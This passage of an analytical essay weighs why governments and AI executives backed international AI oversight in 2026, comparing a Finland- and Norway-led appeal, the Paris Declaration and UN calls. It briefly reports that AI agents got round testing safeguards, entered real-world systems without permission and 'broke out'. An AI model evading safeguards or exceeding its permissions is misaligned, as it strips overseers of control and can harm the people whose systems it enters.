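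Altman's request for incident reports was a direct response to the events of the summer, and he had good reason to make it, since the agents were OpenAI's. But he asked for less in September 2026 than in May 2023, when nothing of the kind had happened. If his choice of institution had depended only on how dangerous he thought AI was, he should have asked for a stronger one. Perhaps he had decided that no American government would accept an inspectorate, or perhaps strict inspection is less attractive to a company that would be among the first inspected; his statements are consistent with either explanation.

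Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He added that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks, so his warning also promoted the company. Earlier that month he had called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Stokel-Walker sees this as a possible break with the industry's usual position that governments should act fast but not delay development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the idea without working out the details. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within about a week of the first calls to slow down.

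A company may want international rules because it believes that AI is dangerous. It may also want them because they would bind its competitors, replace differing national laws, or take so long to negotiate that nothing changes in the meantime. An American company would also benefit from a US-led forum because its own government would lead it. These interests do not show that Altman or Amodei was insincere, since a sincere executive would have much the same ones. But their speeches are weaker evidence of the need for a global body than the same words would be from somebody with nothing to gain.

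Technology companies' conduct is a better guide to their views than their speeches, but it has been mixed. Oweke complained that they call on governments to unite and then fail to turn up "in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. But people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on a new AI commission at the UN's telecommunication agency, and Microsoft and Meta spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue in 2025. Taking part does not prove support for global rules, since Meta used the launch to recommend the American government's AI plan to other countries.

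### Three texts and their signatories

On the day the Panel published its brief, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued an appeal led by Finland and Norway. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they said AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed certain capability thresholds. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

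This is the clearest change of position in 2026. Thirteen months earlier, the same governments had gone along with the consensus for a Panel and a Dialogue that cannot verify anything. This time they mentioned verification and gave the incidents as a reason. They did not mention penalties, and exploring an institution does not commit them to joining one.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed a longer text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and a public collection of test methods and results. Developers agreed to keep the ability to shut down models within their control, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate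 and "consistent with existing practices", wording that lets a company continue much as before.

| | WAICO agreement, July | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments at signing or publication | 29 | 20, plus the European Commission | 9 |
| Companies | None | None | 9 |
| Permanent members of the Security Council | China and Russia | None | France and the United Kingdom |
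| Who would check compliance | Nobody named in the announced aims | Perhaps a new international institution | National authorities, with independent evaluators |
| Penalties | None announced | None | None |

The United States signed none of the three. By November, the proposal for an international institution was also gone. In Paris the signatories left safety standards and oversight to national authorities, and agreed only on "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports. The wording may be weaker because companies had to agree to it, or because the signatories wanted quick results and a new institution takes years. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, so the weaker wording doesn't show that they had given up on an international institution.

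Guterres asked for more than either group. In September, he used his last General Assembly address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). In Barbados on 23 November, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework by 2027, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, comes in time for his deadline, but delegates are not allowed to negotiate there, so governments that want a framework by then will need to start separate talks.

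### Who changed their view, and who repeated it

Most of the prominent speakers in autumn 2026 were repeating earlier positions. Guterres had spoken favourably of an IAEA for AI in June 2023. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that AI was a "double-edged sword" and asked for a treaty against autonomous weapons by 2026, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Bengio briefed the Council at that meeting and again in 2026. At the second briefing, he told its members that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that none of them could contain the threat alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

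In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". Three years earlier, he had helped to propose a moratorium on advanced AI outside a single international consortium. Well before the incidents, a group of former heads of state and Nobel laureates had also asked for binding limits on AI by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). Less than a month before that deadline, governments had not agreed on any.

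This does not show that these people ignore facts about AI. As with The Elders, only good news would really test that, and there was very little in 2026.

In June 2026 the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted a treaty to ban superintelligence. The agents were still active at Hugging Face that month, so he cannot have been responding to the whole affair. His support is more interesting than that of a lifelong champion of the UN, because in 2006 he argued that the world needed many overlapping international organisations and should not expect the UN to do everything. But in 2002 he had called for government control of human biotechnology, with international rules in the long run, so his support for the treaty may reflect a long-standing worry about powerful technologies.

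The governments that did act already leaned towards a UN role. Norway, one of the leaders of the September appeal, funded Camelli and de Mooij's January 2026 paper, which has a chapter titled "Why the UN Must Lead on Global AI Governance". The Norwegian government was thus supporting the case for a UN role months before the agents broke out. The incidents probably affected what it asked for and when, but a government with no such leaning might have responded to the same reports with a stricter national law.

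Some of the people most afraid of AI asked for national laws. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. He called the UN speeches inspiring but said that practical solutions were urgent. He said every country should immediately license AI systems, make companies and executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous research, and bar companies that break the rules from its market. These proposals did not include an international agency. Trump did not share Aguirre's fears, but he also did not look to international institutions, and he rejected global rules that same week.

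A shift in position after an incident is weak evidence that a leader's position is based on facts about AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all leaders base their position on such facts and half on a general belief in international institutions. After a serious incident, 70 percent of the first group call for stronger international control, and 40 percent of the second group do too, because the incident is a good occasion to press for what they already wanted. If a leader makes the call, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 50 to about 64 percent. If commercial or diplomatic interests raise the second group's share from 40 to 60 percent, the same call raises that probability to only about 54 percent.

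In 2019 and 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI. Under Joe Biden it signed the Bletchley Declaration, led the first General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In February 2025 the second Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, and by September it was rejecting global governance outright. AI became far more capable over those years, so if concern about its dangers had driven American policy, support for international rules should have grown. Instead, it collapsed in Trump's second term. A change of president explains much of this, but not why Trump's second administration was more hostile than his first. AI's progress may be part of the reason, since a lead over China was worth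 much more by 2025 than in 2019, and the United States had more to lose by sharing control.
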